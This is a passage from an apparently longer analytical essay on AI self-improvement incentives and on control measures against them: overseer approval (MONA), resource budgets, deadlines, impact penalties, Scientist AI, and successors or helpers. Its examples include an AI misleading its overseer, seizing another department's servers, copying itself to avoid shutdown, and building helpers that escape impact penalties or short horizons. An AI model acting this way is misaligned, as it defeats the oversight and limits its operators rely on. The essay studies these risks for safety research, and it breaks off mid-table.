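Under MONA, whether an AI improves itself depends on its overseer's opinion of self-improvement. Suppose the 100-day improvement in the earlier 1,000-day illustration is a rewrite of the AI's algorithms. The AI earns nothing for the file until it is finished, so on most days its only reward is approval. The chemist overseeing the AI approves of whichever step she expects will finish the project sooner.

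If the chemist correctly believes that the rewrite will double the AI's speed, she approves it. If she thinks it will make the AI only 5 per cent faster, she expects the AI to finish on about day 1,052, so she prefers the chemistry. The AI then has no reason to start the rewrite, even if it knows that she is wrong. She approves only if she expects a speed-up of more than about 11 per cent. The break-even test still applies, but with her estimates in place of the AI's. If her approval were perfect, the AI would improve itself exactly when that was best for the project.

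An overseer may find folding simulators easy to judge, because chemists already use them, but she probably can't tell what a redesigned learning algorithm will do. If she withholds approval from anything she doesn't understand, an agent trained with MONA will favour familiar improvements over deeper ones, much as a quantilizer does. The laboratory may then have to wait longer for its device.

But the AI has an incentive to change the chemist's mind, because its reward depends on her approval. Training can therefore favour a persuasive description of the rewrite over an accurate one. MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step, such as misleading the chemist about today's work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous in it. They warn that this could severely limit very capable systems, and nobody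 knows how small the steps would have to be. An AI that could edit its own program might make an important change in a single step.

Filan raised a case even closer to self-improvement, in which an AI proposes to create a new optimiser, such as a program that searches for good designs. The overseer can see that the program will pursue the goal written in its specification, so she expects a good result and approves. But she can't see how it will get that result, and the method might be one she would have rejected. Lindner agreed that she would in effect be approving the outcome in advance, which MONA is supposed to avoid, and he had no general solution. A rule against approving new optimisers might help, but Filan thought it would be hard to apply because people often don't notice when they are making one.

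## Limits on time, computing power and materials

The laboratory could limit the AI's resources instead of having a chemist approve every step. It might allow ten servers, 700 days and enough material for twenty tests, and let the AI use them as it likes. An AI with 50 days left can't spend 100 days improving its own algorithms. But scarcity also makes improvement useful, since an agent with unlimited time and computing power wouldn't need to save either.

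### Limits inside and outside the goal

A limit can be part of the AI's goal, so that the AI counts exceeding it as failure. It can also be imposed from outside, in which case the AI would do better by exceeding it but currently can't.

Suppose the design takes 1,000 days on the ten servers, and the AI wants to finish as soon as possible. It could spend 100 days doubling the speed of its algorithms and finish on day 600. It could also spend five days breaking into another department's account, which has ten more servers, and finish on day 505. If the limit comes from outside, the AI has a reason to do both and finish on day 305, since the extra servers would also halve the time needed to improve the algorithms. If the limit is part of the goal, a file made with twenty servers has no value to the AI, so it does best to improve its algorithms and finish on day 600. Making the limit part of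 the goal therefore removes the AI's reason to take more servers, but it still has a reason to use the ten more efficiently.

The forum post *The advantage of not being open-ended* proposes a fixed budget for an AI that can improve programs, including itself. The operators give it 10,000,000 processor cycles to divide between improving itself and improving a chess program. It gets another 10,000 cycles to propose a division, then waits for their approval. The post argues that a fixed budget makes the decision simple enough for a less capable system to check.

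A reader replied that a budget isn't enough if the AI still wants the best possible chess program. It would keep searching for ways around the budget, such as running a successor on another computer, persuading the operators to give it more, or exploiting a bug. The operators could only hope that the search failed. The reader preferred a goal that needs only limited resources, which is also how Arbital defines a task. Yudkowsky likewise objects to simple blocks on self-improvement because the operators' only protection would be something the AI wants to defeat. Arbital's *Limited AGI* sums up the alternative as "don't run the search".

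The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems has only an outside limit, because its goal doesn't mention how many resources it uses.

If the goal includes the limit, the laboratory still has to define what counts towards that limit. An AI might pay another company's system to do part of the design, treat the answer as data, and conclude that it has used only ten servers.

### Deadlines

In the earlier example, the design takes 1,000 days at the AI's starting speed, and each 100-day round of self-improvement doubles that speed. The AI finishes on day 600 after one round, day 450 after two, day 425 after three and day 462.5 after four. Suppose its only goal is to deliver the file by a deadline, with no preference for finishing early.

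With a deadline of 1,000 days or more, the AI can start on the chemistry and doesn't need to improve itself. With a deadline of 700 days, it will fail unless it improves itself. With 400 days, it will fail whatever it does, since even its fastest plan takes 425. Shortening the deadline can therefore give the AI a reason to improve itself, and any deadline short enough to remove that reason also makes the task impossible.

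| Deadline in days | Rounds that meet the deadline | Final speed, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 to 9 | 1 to 512 times |
| 700 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 64 times |
| 500 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 16 times |
| 425 | 3 | 8 times |
| 400 | none | – |

A tighter deadline lowers the maximum amount of self-improvement the AI can fit in, which matters if the AI wants to be as sure of its design as possible. But it also raises the minimum needed to do the job.

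A 1,000-day deadline removes the need for improvement only if the design takes no more than 1,000 days. Suppose it is equally likely to need 800 or 1,200 days of work. If the AI starts immediately, it has an even chance of meeting the deadline. If it first spends 100 days doubling its speed, it will finish on day 500 or day 700. It can't start work and improve itself only if the design proves to need 1,200 days, because it wouldn't find that out until day 800, and the remaining work would then take at least another 300 days however much it improved itself. To remove the need for improvement, the laboratory would have to allow 1,200 days, and in original research nobody may know the longest time the work could take.

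When the AI can't meet the deadline, whether it has a reason to keep running depends on whether the deadline is part of its goal. Suppose the laboratory plans to switch the AI off on day 400, but the AI would value the file just as much on day 425. Its only way to succeed is to keep running, perhaps by persuading the staff to postpone the shutdown or by copying itself to another computer. If the AI counts a late file as a failure, it gains nothing by running longer.

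### A fixed computing budget

*The advantage of not being open-ended* compares self-improvement to sharpening an axe. A woodcutter with ten trees to fell should keep sharpening until another minute of it would save only six seconds per tree. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, called the general rule the "Resource Balance Principle", under which a system should divide a fixed resource so that a little more would be equally useful in every use. For example, if extra memory would speed up one program more than another, the system should move some memory from the second to the first. An AI with a fixed computing budget should likewise work on itself only as long as that helps the design more than using the same computing on chemistry would.

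Economists call the value of a little more of a limited resource its shadow price. Here, it is how much the AI's best result would improve if the laboratory allowed it one more unit of the resource. If the AI already has more than it can use, the shadow price is zero. For example, an AI that is certain to finish by day 1,000 and has no other goal gains nothing from an extra day.

Suppose the AI looks for the pollutant cutter by testing candidate structures on a computer. Each test takes one server-day and has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a good structure. The AI could also improve itself by spending 50 server-days writing an algorithm that halves the computing each test needs. These numbers are again invented.

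| Budget in server-days | Chance of success with the present algorithm | Chance after writing the cheaper algorithm | Gain from ten more server-days, using whichever algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 0.0001 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 85.1% | 0.30 points |
| 500 | 39.4% | 59.4% | 0.81 points |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.79 points |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0% | 0.95 points |

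With 5,000 server-days, the more efficient algorithm adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success. With 1,000, it adds about 22 points, because the AI is much more likely to run out of computing before it finds a good structure. With 100, the algorithm makes no difference to the chance of success, and with 50, developing it would leave no computing for the chemistry.

The shadow price, in the last column, rises as the budget shrinks from 5,000 server-days to 100. It is lower at 50, where even ten more server-days would not make the more efficient algorithm worth writing. But an AI with 50 server-days still has more to gain from ten extra ones than an AI with 500 does. If the limit comes from outside, a very tight budget may therefore remove the reason for self-improvement but leave a strong reason to get hold of other people's computers.

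A shortage of materials can also make better software more valuable. Suppose the AI has enough material for 20 physical tests, and one in 100 of its designs works. It has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. If a better simulator raised the success rate to one in ten, that chance would be 88 per cent. With enough material for 500 tests, the AI would have a 99 per cent chance even with its old simulator, so the better one would add very little. Limiting the AI's materials may be sensible for other reasons, but it gives the AI more reason to improve its software.

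### Taking risks when little is left

Limits can also change an agent's attitude to risk. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, modelled an agent that acts for a fixed number of rounds and tries to maximize its total reward. Its rewards, which can be negative, go into a budget. If the budget is b and the next reward is R, the new budget is

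b + max(−b, R).

The budget can't fall below zero, and the agent has to stop if it reaches zero.

Under this rule, the agent can't lose more than it has, so it ignores part of the possible loss from a large gamble. But if it runs out, it also loses all its later rewards, which gives it a reason to be cautious. When its budget is small, the agent tends to gamble if few rounds are left, because it has little future reward to protect, and to play safe if many are left. When its budget is large enough, it chooses the action with the best average reward.

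One of their examples is a game in which the player starts with $1. In each round, the player can take a certain $1 or toss a coin to win or lose $10. The toss gains nothing on average, but a player with $1 can lose only that dollar. In a three-round game, a player who tosses first and then plays as well as possible ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. In a ten-round game, taking the dollar first is better, with an average of $11 compared with $10. Several reasoning models made the same choices in an informal trial.

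Self-improvement could be a similar gamble. Suppose the pollutant-cutting AI has 100 server-days left but needs 300 to finish, so it will certainly fail if it carries on as it is. A hurried, untested redesign of its algorithms with a 5 per cent chance of success would then be its best plan, even if the redesign would probably ruin its software. So an AI with a tight budget might be careful early in a project and reckless near the end. This conclusion goes beyond the model, which has one resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, and doesn't include self-improvement. The model's agent can also earn more budget, which the laboratory's AI can't.

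Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that harsher penalties do not effectively stop the gambling, because the agent already ignores any loss larger than its remaining budget. They suggest rewarding the safe alternative instead, though this is certain to work only if the safe and risky actions lead to entirely different outcomes. The laboratory could, for example, give the AI credit for a well-documented partial design.

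### What limits can rule out

Limits can still make some improvements impossible. If building a successor would take 300,000 server-days and the AI has 1,000, it can't build one unless it gets more. An AI with tasks of limited scope may need only limited materials and thinking ability, which *Limited AGI* gives as a general reason for hope. In that case, the laboratory could provide enough for the chemistry but too little for a dramatic improvement.

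A computing budget large enough for the AI to do the task without improving itself also leaves room for every improvement that would save computing, because making such an improvement and then doing the task takes less computing than doing the task directly. The budget rules out only improvements that use more computing than they save, and an AI that wants to use as little computing as possible already has no reason to make those. A budget is more useful against an AI that wants ever more certainty about its design, since that AI might otherwise improve itself indefinitely.

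A limit can be more effective if it applies to something that self-improvement needs and the chemistry doesn't. Training a successor might require 10,000 chips at once, while the chemistry needs only 100. The laboratory could then provide only 100, which would prevent the training without hindering the chemistry. This is enough only if every dangerous improvement needs more than the laboratory provides. An AI might need only a week on one server to develop a new algorithm, and nobody knows how much ability it could gain with so little computing power.

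The limits also have to cover anything the AI could use in place of the restricted resources, including outside help. If the limits are not part of the AI's goal, they have to hold even when the AI would benefit from breaking them. They must also last for the whole project, because an agent with a limited ability to change itself may achieve almost unlimited change over a long time, as Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) note in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*.

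They also found a danger in giving a self-modifying agent too little computing power to reason well. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point a day, has a discount factor g, and always makes choices whose value is within a small margin e of the best available. By day t, self-modification may have reduced the value of the agent's future by as much as

e / g^(t − 1),

up to the whole of that value. With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the possible loss reaches everything by about day 918. On the first day, rewards that far away are worth so little to the agent that losing all of them falls within its margin of error. It might therefore accept a change that eventually ruins its work.

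This is a worst case for an agent that can change anything about itself and never has to stop. Tětek and colleagues leave a full analysis of projects with a fixed end to later research. Still, an AI with very little computing power might make a harmful change to itself by mistake, even if that limit had removed every good reason to change.

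## Building an agent that does not want to improve itself

Tight budgets and deadlines often don't remove an AI's reason to improve itself, and sometimes they strengthen it. A laboratory might do better to build an AI that lacks that reason from the start. Proposals range from an agent that takes one small order at a time to a system that only answers questions and has no goals.

### One small order at a time

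The most general of these designs is the task-directed agent, which carries out a series of bounded tasks that people order. If the laboratory wanted a pollutant cutter, it might order twenty candidate shapes, look at them, and then order a simulation of the best three in river water, rather than leave the agent to work alone for three years. The agent can ask questions before and during its work, such as whether the device has to survive freezing. Its builders can also try to give it only as much ability as the orders require.

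Yudkowsky, who developed the idea, warns that a task-directed agent would not automatically refrain from improving itself. He claims only that builders could in principle limit its power to what its tasks require, if they can solve the safety problems involved.

Small orders make large improvements less worthwhile. The 100-day improvement from the earlier examples saves time only on a task longer than 200 days. If the laboratory splits the 1,000-day design into fifty 20-day orders, and the agent cares only about the current order, this improvement is never worth making. But a one-day improvement that doubles the agent's speed still saves nine days on a 20-day order. The chemists also have to know which 20-day job to order next, so they need much of the foresight that MONA requires of an overseer.

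The agent's questions help only if it asks the right ones. If it asks to rewrite its own search algorithm, the laboratory can refuse. But to ask, the agent has to recognise that this rewrite matters more than the hundreds of small programs it writes in an ordinary week.

It is also hard to limit an AI's abilities to those its task requires. Arbital points out that a general AI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so builders can't set the two abilities at different levels. Similarly, the skill an AI uses to debug a folding simulator is probably much the same as the one it would need to debug itself.

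### Known algorithms and the calculator

A known-algorithm agent gets its strength from hardware instead of new methods. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes one that runs well-understood algorithms on a very large computing cluster and designs nanotechnology, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. Such an agent would be much easier to inspect than one that rewrites itself. If its builders have learned how it represents a protein, they can still understand that representation next month. They also need to check its limits for only one design, not for every design it might turn itself into.

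The builders give up whatever ability self-improvement would have added. In the earlier example of repeated rounds, an AI that improves itself can finish the 1,000-day design on day 425. A known-algorithm agent could match that with about 2.4 times as many servers, if its speed grows in proportion to its hardware. It would need about 13 times as many to match the self-improving AI on the 10,000-day design, which takes that AI about 756 days, including six rounds of improvement. According to Arbital, nobody knows whether a known-algorithm agent could be the first to reach a pivotal level of ability, and this is one reason MIRI doesn't restrict its research to such agents.

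Builders who intend to make a known-algorithm agent may still not get one. People can't rewrite their own brains to do arithmetic better, so they invented calculators. Similarly, an AI that can't edit its own program could write a separate program that searches for molecules better than it does, and then leave more and more of its thinking to that program. Its builders would still understand the original algorithms, but the new program would be doing most of the thinking.

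The risk is greatest when the agent thinks very differently from how it would prefer to think. Constant supervision might catch most of its substitutes for thinking, but could miss some. Builders therefore need an agent that is fairly content with how it thinks, and building one requires some of the theory of self-modifying agents that they hoped to avoid.

### Removing the reason instead of blocking the act

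Suppose the laboratory makes the AI's program files read-only, and this gives each attempt to change them a 99.9 per cent chance of being blocked (an invented figure). An AI with no reason to change its program might try once by accident and would almost certainly fail, but an AI with a reason could keep trying. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded would be about 63 per cent, and a capable AI would also learn from its failures.

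Yudkowsky wants builders to remove the AI's incentive to improve itself. He thinks the first AGIs should probably not improve themselves as fast as they can, because a large jump in ability between training and use is one of the main reasons he expects alignment to be hard. After such a jump, the builders would be relying on a different system from the one they tested. If builders only block self-improvement, the AI's code contains something the AI would remove if it could. A block may still be useful as a second line of defence.

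He calls removing the incentive a "very strong desideratum", something a safe design would need, but gives no method for doing it, and the problem remains unsolved. According to Arbital, becoming more effective is useful "in all sorts of places", so builders would presumably have to remove the incentive in every one of them. For example, if they made the AI count any change to its own program as a failure, it would have a reason not to rewrite its learning algorithm, but it could still want the equivalent of a calculator.

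### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that known-algorithm agents were a useful category. In a discussion attached to Arbital's entry, he argued that self-modification is not meaningfully different from AI systems helping to design AI. Engineers already use powerful software to build AI, and he expected their tools to improve until people have nothing useful to add. Better tools could either increase or reduce people's understanding of the systems they build.

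Christiano also argued that if people can align this year's AI systems, letting those systems help design next year's adds little difficulty. An aligned AI would leave its algorithms alone if its operators wanted that. If it built an uncontrolled AI anyway, the alignment would already have failed, so self-modification would not be the cause. He thought the distinction might matter if AI could improve extremely fast, because a small failure inside a careful project could then produce a dangerous competitor. Otherwise, he saw known-algorithm agents as another kind of inefficient AI, which would succeed only if the world coordinated to avoid more efficient kinds.

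Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about competitors like that. He expected AI systems that design AI to be no help with alignment. He gave the example of Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat, which improved itself somewhat, while Lenat had to handle all the problems of control himself. Yudkowsky also said that a known-algorithm agent can learn. A neural network, for example, improves during training, but its builders still understand the algorithm. He wanted to exclude improvements that would make important parts of the system very hard to understand. This approach is practical only if a well-funded organisation can forgo such improvements without falling behind a smaller one that uses them.

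Christiano was not convinced. He accepted that AI might be worse at alignment than at making AI more capable, since engineers can test whether a system is more capable but may have to ask a person whether it is safe. He did not think this would make AI useless for alignment. He also agreed that keeping the same design for longer can make control easier, but considered this an ordinary trade of efficiency for safety.

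Christiano's second objection is convincing for an AI that already does what its operators want. It is less helpful for an AI whose only goal is the pollutant cutter, because the laboratory can't assume that this AI is aligned. He may also be wrong that the laboratory can't recover from the first failure. If the AI has only rented a server without permission, the laboratory can probably correct it. That would be much harder if the AI had also replaced the algorithms its builders knew how to inspect.

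Yudkowsky's distinction also has borderline cases. Another reader asked about an agent that keeps finding better features (the patterns it uses to make sense of data) and training itself on them. Such an agent might become very capable without rewriting any code. By Yudkowsky's standard, whether this counts as self-improvement would depend on how well people still understood the agent, which is a matter of degree.

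### Penalizing impact

Another approach is to penalize an AI for changing the world in large ways, whether the changes are good or bad. Arbital's *Low impact* explains the hope that "have fewer side effects" will be easier to teach than a complete list of effects to avoid. In one version, the builders compare each plan with doing nothing and make the penalty proportional to

the expected distance between the plan's outcome and the outcome of doing nothing.

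If the AI seized a chemical plant to test its pollutant cutter, the world would be very different from how it would otherwise have been, so the penalty would be large. If the AI only rewrote its own algorithms, it would change the contents of some computer memory, which would hardly count under a penalty based on how far matter moves. The AI might even reduce its penalty by improving itself, since servers that finished sooner would use less electricity. The penalty would cover what the AI later did to the outside world with its improved abilities, but not the improvement itself.

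Builders could instead define impact as a change in what the AI is able to do. Suppose they list four goals: folding proteins, playing chess, proving theorems and making money. Before each step, the AI estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well it could pursue each goal after taking the step and after doing nothing. The step's impact is the average size of the four differences. The builders divide the impact by an allowance of 0.2 and subtract the result from the value of the file, which is 1.

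| Step | Change in folding | Change in each of the other three goals | Average change | Value of the file after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a folding simulator | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Redesign its learning algorithm | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 |

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the AI would write the simulator if it needed one, but would not redesign itself even if that were the only way to produce the file. The penalty separates building a narrow tool from becoming more capable in general, which is the distinction the laboratory cares about. Splitting the redesign into a hundred small steps wouldn't help the AI, because the penalties would add up. The builders would have to measure the AI's abilities right after each step, or it could improve itself, finish the file and undo the improvement before they checked.

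The result depends on the list of goals and the allowance. If folding were the only goal on the list, the two steps would receive the same penalty. The laboratory could raise the allowance to 0.5 if it found that the AI couldn't design the device without a redesign. The redesign would then leave a value of 0.2, so the AI would go ahead. But the higher allowance would also permit other plans, and the laboratory might not know what those plans were.

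An impact penalty can also conflict with the purpose of the task. Arbital's example is an AI that cures cancer but keeps the death rate where it was to reduce the cure's impact. The pollutant cutter is supposed to change rivers, so an AI with a simple penalty might look for a way to cancel that change. The builders could exempt the finished device's effects from the penalty, but this would also exempt the effects of a device that copied itself and spread.

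An impact penalty can even create a reason for self-improvement. An AI that wants its impact to be as small as possible can always look for a plan with slightly less impact, and improving itself would help it search. Yudkowsky once saw a proposed formula with a denominator that could get very close to zero. An agent that followed it would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

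Self-improvement might also stop the penalty from working. An AI with a simple model of the world may believe that most actions leave most things untouched. With a better model, it would realise that every action has some tiny effect on everything. If the penalty counts how many things an action affects, every action would then receive the maximum penalty, so the penalty would no longer influence what the AI does.

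Arbital also suggests using an impact measure to decide what an AI should ask its operators about. The AI would list the largest effects of its plan, and the operators would approve or reject them. If the measure included changes in ability, a redesign of the AI's algorithms would be near the top of the list. This would help even if nobody finds an impact penalty that is safe to rely on alone.

### A scientist without goals

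In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI that isn't an agent. Its world model generates theories that might explain the available data and gives each a probability. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. If the chemists asked whether a certain structure would still work after a week in river water, it might return 0.3. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.

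Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world to be dangerous. Scientist AI has intelligence, but it can act only by giving answers, and its builders try to ensure it has no goals. A system that has no preference between a finished pollutant cutter and an unfinished one has no reason to improve itself in order to finish the cutter.

Whether a system has a goal of its own depends on how it is trained. A system that tried to be as accurate as possible over the long term would have one, and might pursue it by making the world more predictable or by acquiring a better mind. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and its training score would not depend on the effects of its answers. Its preference for short theories should also make hidden goals less likely, because a theory that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less probable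 before any data is seen. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden agenda to require many more than ten bits, but they say the threat needs further research.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes the proposal as a bet on architecture (*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, 2025), in which growing ability goes into theories and predictions instead of open-ended action. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show mathematically that the bet is a good one. They group possible predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

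C × R.

If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The argument would apply to a predictor that misled the chemists over hundreds of questions to get itself upgraded, but not to an honest mistake about whether an upgrade was safe.

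### Whether answers are enough for a long engineering job

Scientist AI would do research in a cycle. It would consider several theories and suggest experiments to help distinguish them, people would carry out the experiments, and the results would be added to the data for the next round. Suppose a prototype of the pollutant cutter fails, and the two most likely explanations are that it folds wrongly and that sunlight destroys it. The system would favour an experiment whose expected result differs between those two explanations.

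Engineers also have to find a design. They could write a simple program that queries Scientist AI about a million candidate structures and reports the most promising one. The program searches only over molecules, so improving the AI is not among its options. Chemists would have to describe the right set of candidates, and for a very hard device they may not be able to.

They might then ask a more open question, such as which plan is most likely to produce the device within 700 days. In the earlier deadline example, every successful plan includes at least one round of self-improvement, so an accurate answer would recommend improving the AI, even though the system answering has no goal of being improved. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, because choosing the plans most likely to succeed can resemble maximizing a reward.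 They suggest that another copy of Scientist AI check for harmful answers before anyone sees them.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI used as such a check can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. Bengio and colleagues require the checker to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, but then it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI. One possible reason is that an agent can carry out a long project without people managing every step.

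*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes another way to reduce that burden. It argues that if Scientist AI is feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" that follows established engineering practice. The Engineer AI would discuss the requirements with the user and use its world model to prove that the device was safe enough. Ordinary software could then check the proof, since checking a proof is easier than finding one. The proof for the pollutant cutter would be only as reliable as the system's model of the river.

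Without something like this, people would have to make many decisions. If the design took 20,000 decisions, a chemist spending ten minutes on each would need about 417 eight-hour days. Laboratory staff would be tempted to write a program that submitted the questions, acted on the answers and fed the results back in. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The 2026 proposal keeps any such agency in separate code that people can inspect, but Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover whether the resulting agents would be safe. If the program's goal was to finish the pollutant cutter, and improving the predictor was the quickest way to do it, the program would have a reason to improve the predictor.

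## Successors, copies and helpers

Each limit discussed so far applies to only one system. A laboratory can give its AI a threshold, a short horizon, a computing budget or an impact penalty, but a program the AI writes will have none of these limits unless the AI includes them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same problem for an agent called Emmy. She must either avoid starting intelligent subsystems when she reasons or keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with her goals.

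### Building instead of rewriting

An AI that rewrites itself starts from its present program, so its limits stay in place unless the change removes them, whereas an AI that builds a successor from scratch has to put every limit in again. Building a successor also means there are two agents. The original can carry on with the chemistry and check the successor's work, but the two may compete for the same ten servers.

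To copy itself, an AI only has to copy a long list of numbers, which carries over its limits along with its abilities. If it accepts any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success, so will its copies. To make an equally able copy without this threshold, it would have to find the right numbers to change or retrain the copy, which might alter other things too. But a limit on how much each agent may use can fail without any such change. If each agent may use 1,000 server-days, an AI with nine copies has 10,000 to use.

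### A helper that avoids the penalty

Armstrong, who had argued that satisficers want to become maximisers, showed in 2020 how a helper can defeat an impact penalty. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot on a grid that earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. Its builders penalize it for becoming more *able* to reach a red button than it would have been had it done nothing. The robot starts eight steps from the red button. It can reach the blue button by a short corridor that passes close to the red one or by a long corridor that stays away from it.

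Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step. The robot's ability to reach the red button is then 0.9^8, or about 0.43, at the start, and 0.9 when it is one step away. Walking past the button therefore brings a penalty of up to 0.47, multiplied by a weight the builders chose, even if the robot never presses it. If that weight is large, the robot has to take the long corridor.

But the robot can also build a second robot from parts lying nearby and send it down the short corridor. The second robot passes right beside the red button, while the first is still eight steps away and gets no penalty.

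This works only if the second robot doesn't take orders about the red button. If the first could shout "go south" and the second would obey, the first would in effect be one step from the button. The agent avoids the penalty by giving up some control, so the penalty favours helpers that nobody can fully direct.

The builders could try to count the helper's abilities as well, but they would first need a way to recognise a helper. Armstrong compares a helper to a boulder rolling past the red button. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to go south makes little sense, and it isn't obvious that the question makes more sense for a helper whose program never lets it go south.

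The helper's freedom depends on what the builders compare the robot's actions with. If they compare each action with doing nothing for one step, the robot can program its helper to wait two turns and then act without restriction. Building the helper doesn't change the robot's own ability to reach the red button, and afterwards the robot can do nothing forever without penalty. If they compare the present with a world in which the robot did nothing from the beginning, the helper still has to keep off the red button, though it can become quite capable of pressing it. Penalties for becoming too weak work better, since a robot that gave its only legs to an independent helper would still be penalized.

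A penalty on changes in ability can fail in the same way for the pollutant cutter. In the earlier example with four listed goals, the file was worth 0.5 after the penalty if the AI wrote a folding simulator, and −1 if it redesigned itself. If the AI instead builds a successor that is much better at all four but ignores any request unrelated to folding, its own ability to play chess, prove theorems or make money doesn't change. The file is then worth 0.5, the same as with the simulator, even though the successor is a generally more capable AI and the simulator is a narrow tool.

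Readers disagreed about how serious the loophole is. One thought a robust measure would have to include details of the setting, much as people consider a child's age when deciding whether the parents are responsible for a broken vase. Another replied that simple measures already work in complex environments. That is reassuring about ordinary side effects, but this loophole can't be tested with agents that are unable to build helpers.

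### Far-sighted helpers for short-sighted agents

A short horizon has a similar weakness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the laboratory's AI cares only about how much work gets done in the next eight hours. It can work alone or spend an hour building a helper that works three times as fast. Only one of them can use the servers at a time. Giving the helper the same short horizon would take another hour.

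| Plan | Hours of work left | Work done, in hours at the original speed |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 8 | 8 |
| Build a helper with a short horizon | 6 | 18 |
| Build a helper without one | 7 | 21 |

The AI has most reason to leave the time limit out of the helper's goal, because the AI gives no weight to anything that happens after today. The helper may then spend the following year acquiring computers.

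An agent designed to be indifferent to something has the same problem. If its builders make it indifferent to being switched off, it has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to make its helpers indifferent. It could build a helper that resists being switched off, and then switch itself off. If the builders gave the agent no credit for anything that happened after it switched itself off, it would have less reason to leave the work to the helper, but it would still lose nothing by building the helper.

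In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger mentioned that a myopic agent might turn itself into another kind of agent or start up non-myopic ones, but he called these problems "really not that hard to solve". As proof that a solution exists, he cited LCDT, under which an agent assumes it can't influence other agents. He accepted that most kinds of agent, if told to imitate something safe, would acquire instrumental goals that made them unsafe, but he believed some fairly simple kinds would not.

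His approach is most convincing when the agent's goal covers only its next output, because code for a helper would then be the wrong output. But the goal of the AI in the table is a result, to get as much work as possible done by this evening, and a helper is a good way to achieve it.

A later commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thinks that reinforcement learning, in suitable training environments, already encourages several of the properties the post requires of a decision theory, such as refusing to cooperate with copies. But the ban on self-modification seems "hard to guarantee" to the commenter, because long-term values would probably prevail as the agent reasons further.

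### Why an AI might fear its successor

The agents discussed so far had no reason to avoid building a successor. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs capable of self-improvement would have a strong reason to avoid it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, which Lawfare published in 2024, claims that a more capable AI threatens the AI that makes it for the same reasons that it threatens people. An AI of any ability can have almost any goal, so a stronger system won't necessarily want what its maker wants, and making it do so is hard. If its goals differ, it will probably still want resources and its own survival, and may pursue them in ways that harm its maker.

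His example is an AI that makes paperclips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector begins to dismantle the computers that the paperclip maker runs on, and the paperclip maker is too weak to stop it.

The paperclip maker could give its successor a copy of its own goal instead. But if that goal counts only the paperclips each AI makes itself, the two would be competitors. They could share a single scoring program, so that a success for one counted for both. Salib thinks this would fail too, because an AI may not value what its training rewarded.

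He describes an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. Researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys for themselves, although the training rewarded only open chests.

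An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI would consider the metal wasted. The original AI can't simply copy its goal of bending metal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

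Salib thinks this is the normal result of training with rewards. Many goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so an AI is likely to find an unintended goal before the intended one. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones. And developers discard systems that show early signs of pursuing the reward signal itself.

The AI designing the pollutant cutter faces the same uncertainty. If the laboratory trained it on chemists' ratings, it may have learned to value well-folded proteins. A successor trained on the same ratings might instead learn to value impressing chemists, which would make it a poor choice to finish the device.

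An AI that rewrote its own program would still face this danger. If it retrains itself, it may end up with different goals, which by its present standards is as bad as building a rival. One suggested remedy is to change a little at a time and keep backups. Salib, writing on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, answered that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals and so wouldn't restore the backup. He thought an AI might be able to predict such a change just before it happened and stop, but he wasn't sure. An unchanged copy could also be responsible for restoring the backup, but it would have to overrule a more capable system.

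### Which ability comes first

This danger would not deter an AI that didn't see it, or one that could avoid it by reliably passing on its goals. Salib therefore considers three abilities: improving AI, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved AI with the goals of the AI that makes it. The outcome depends on the order in which these abilities appear.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people |
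|---|---|---|
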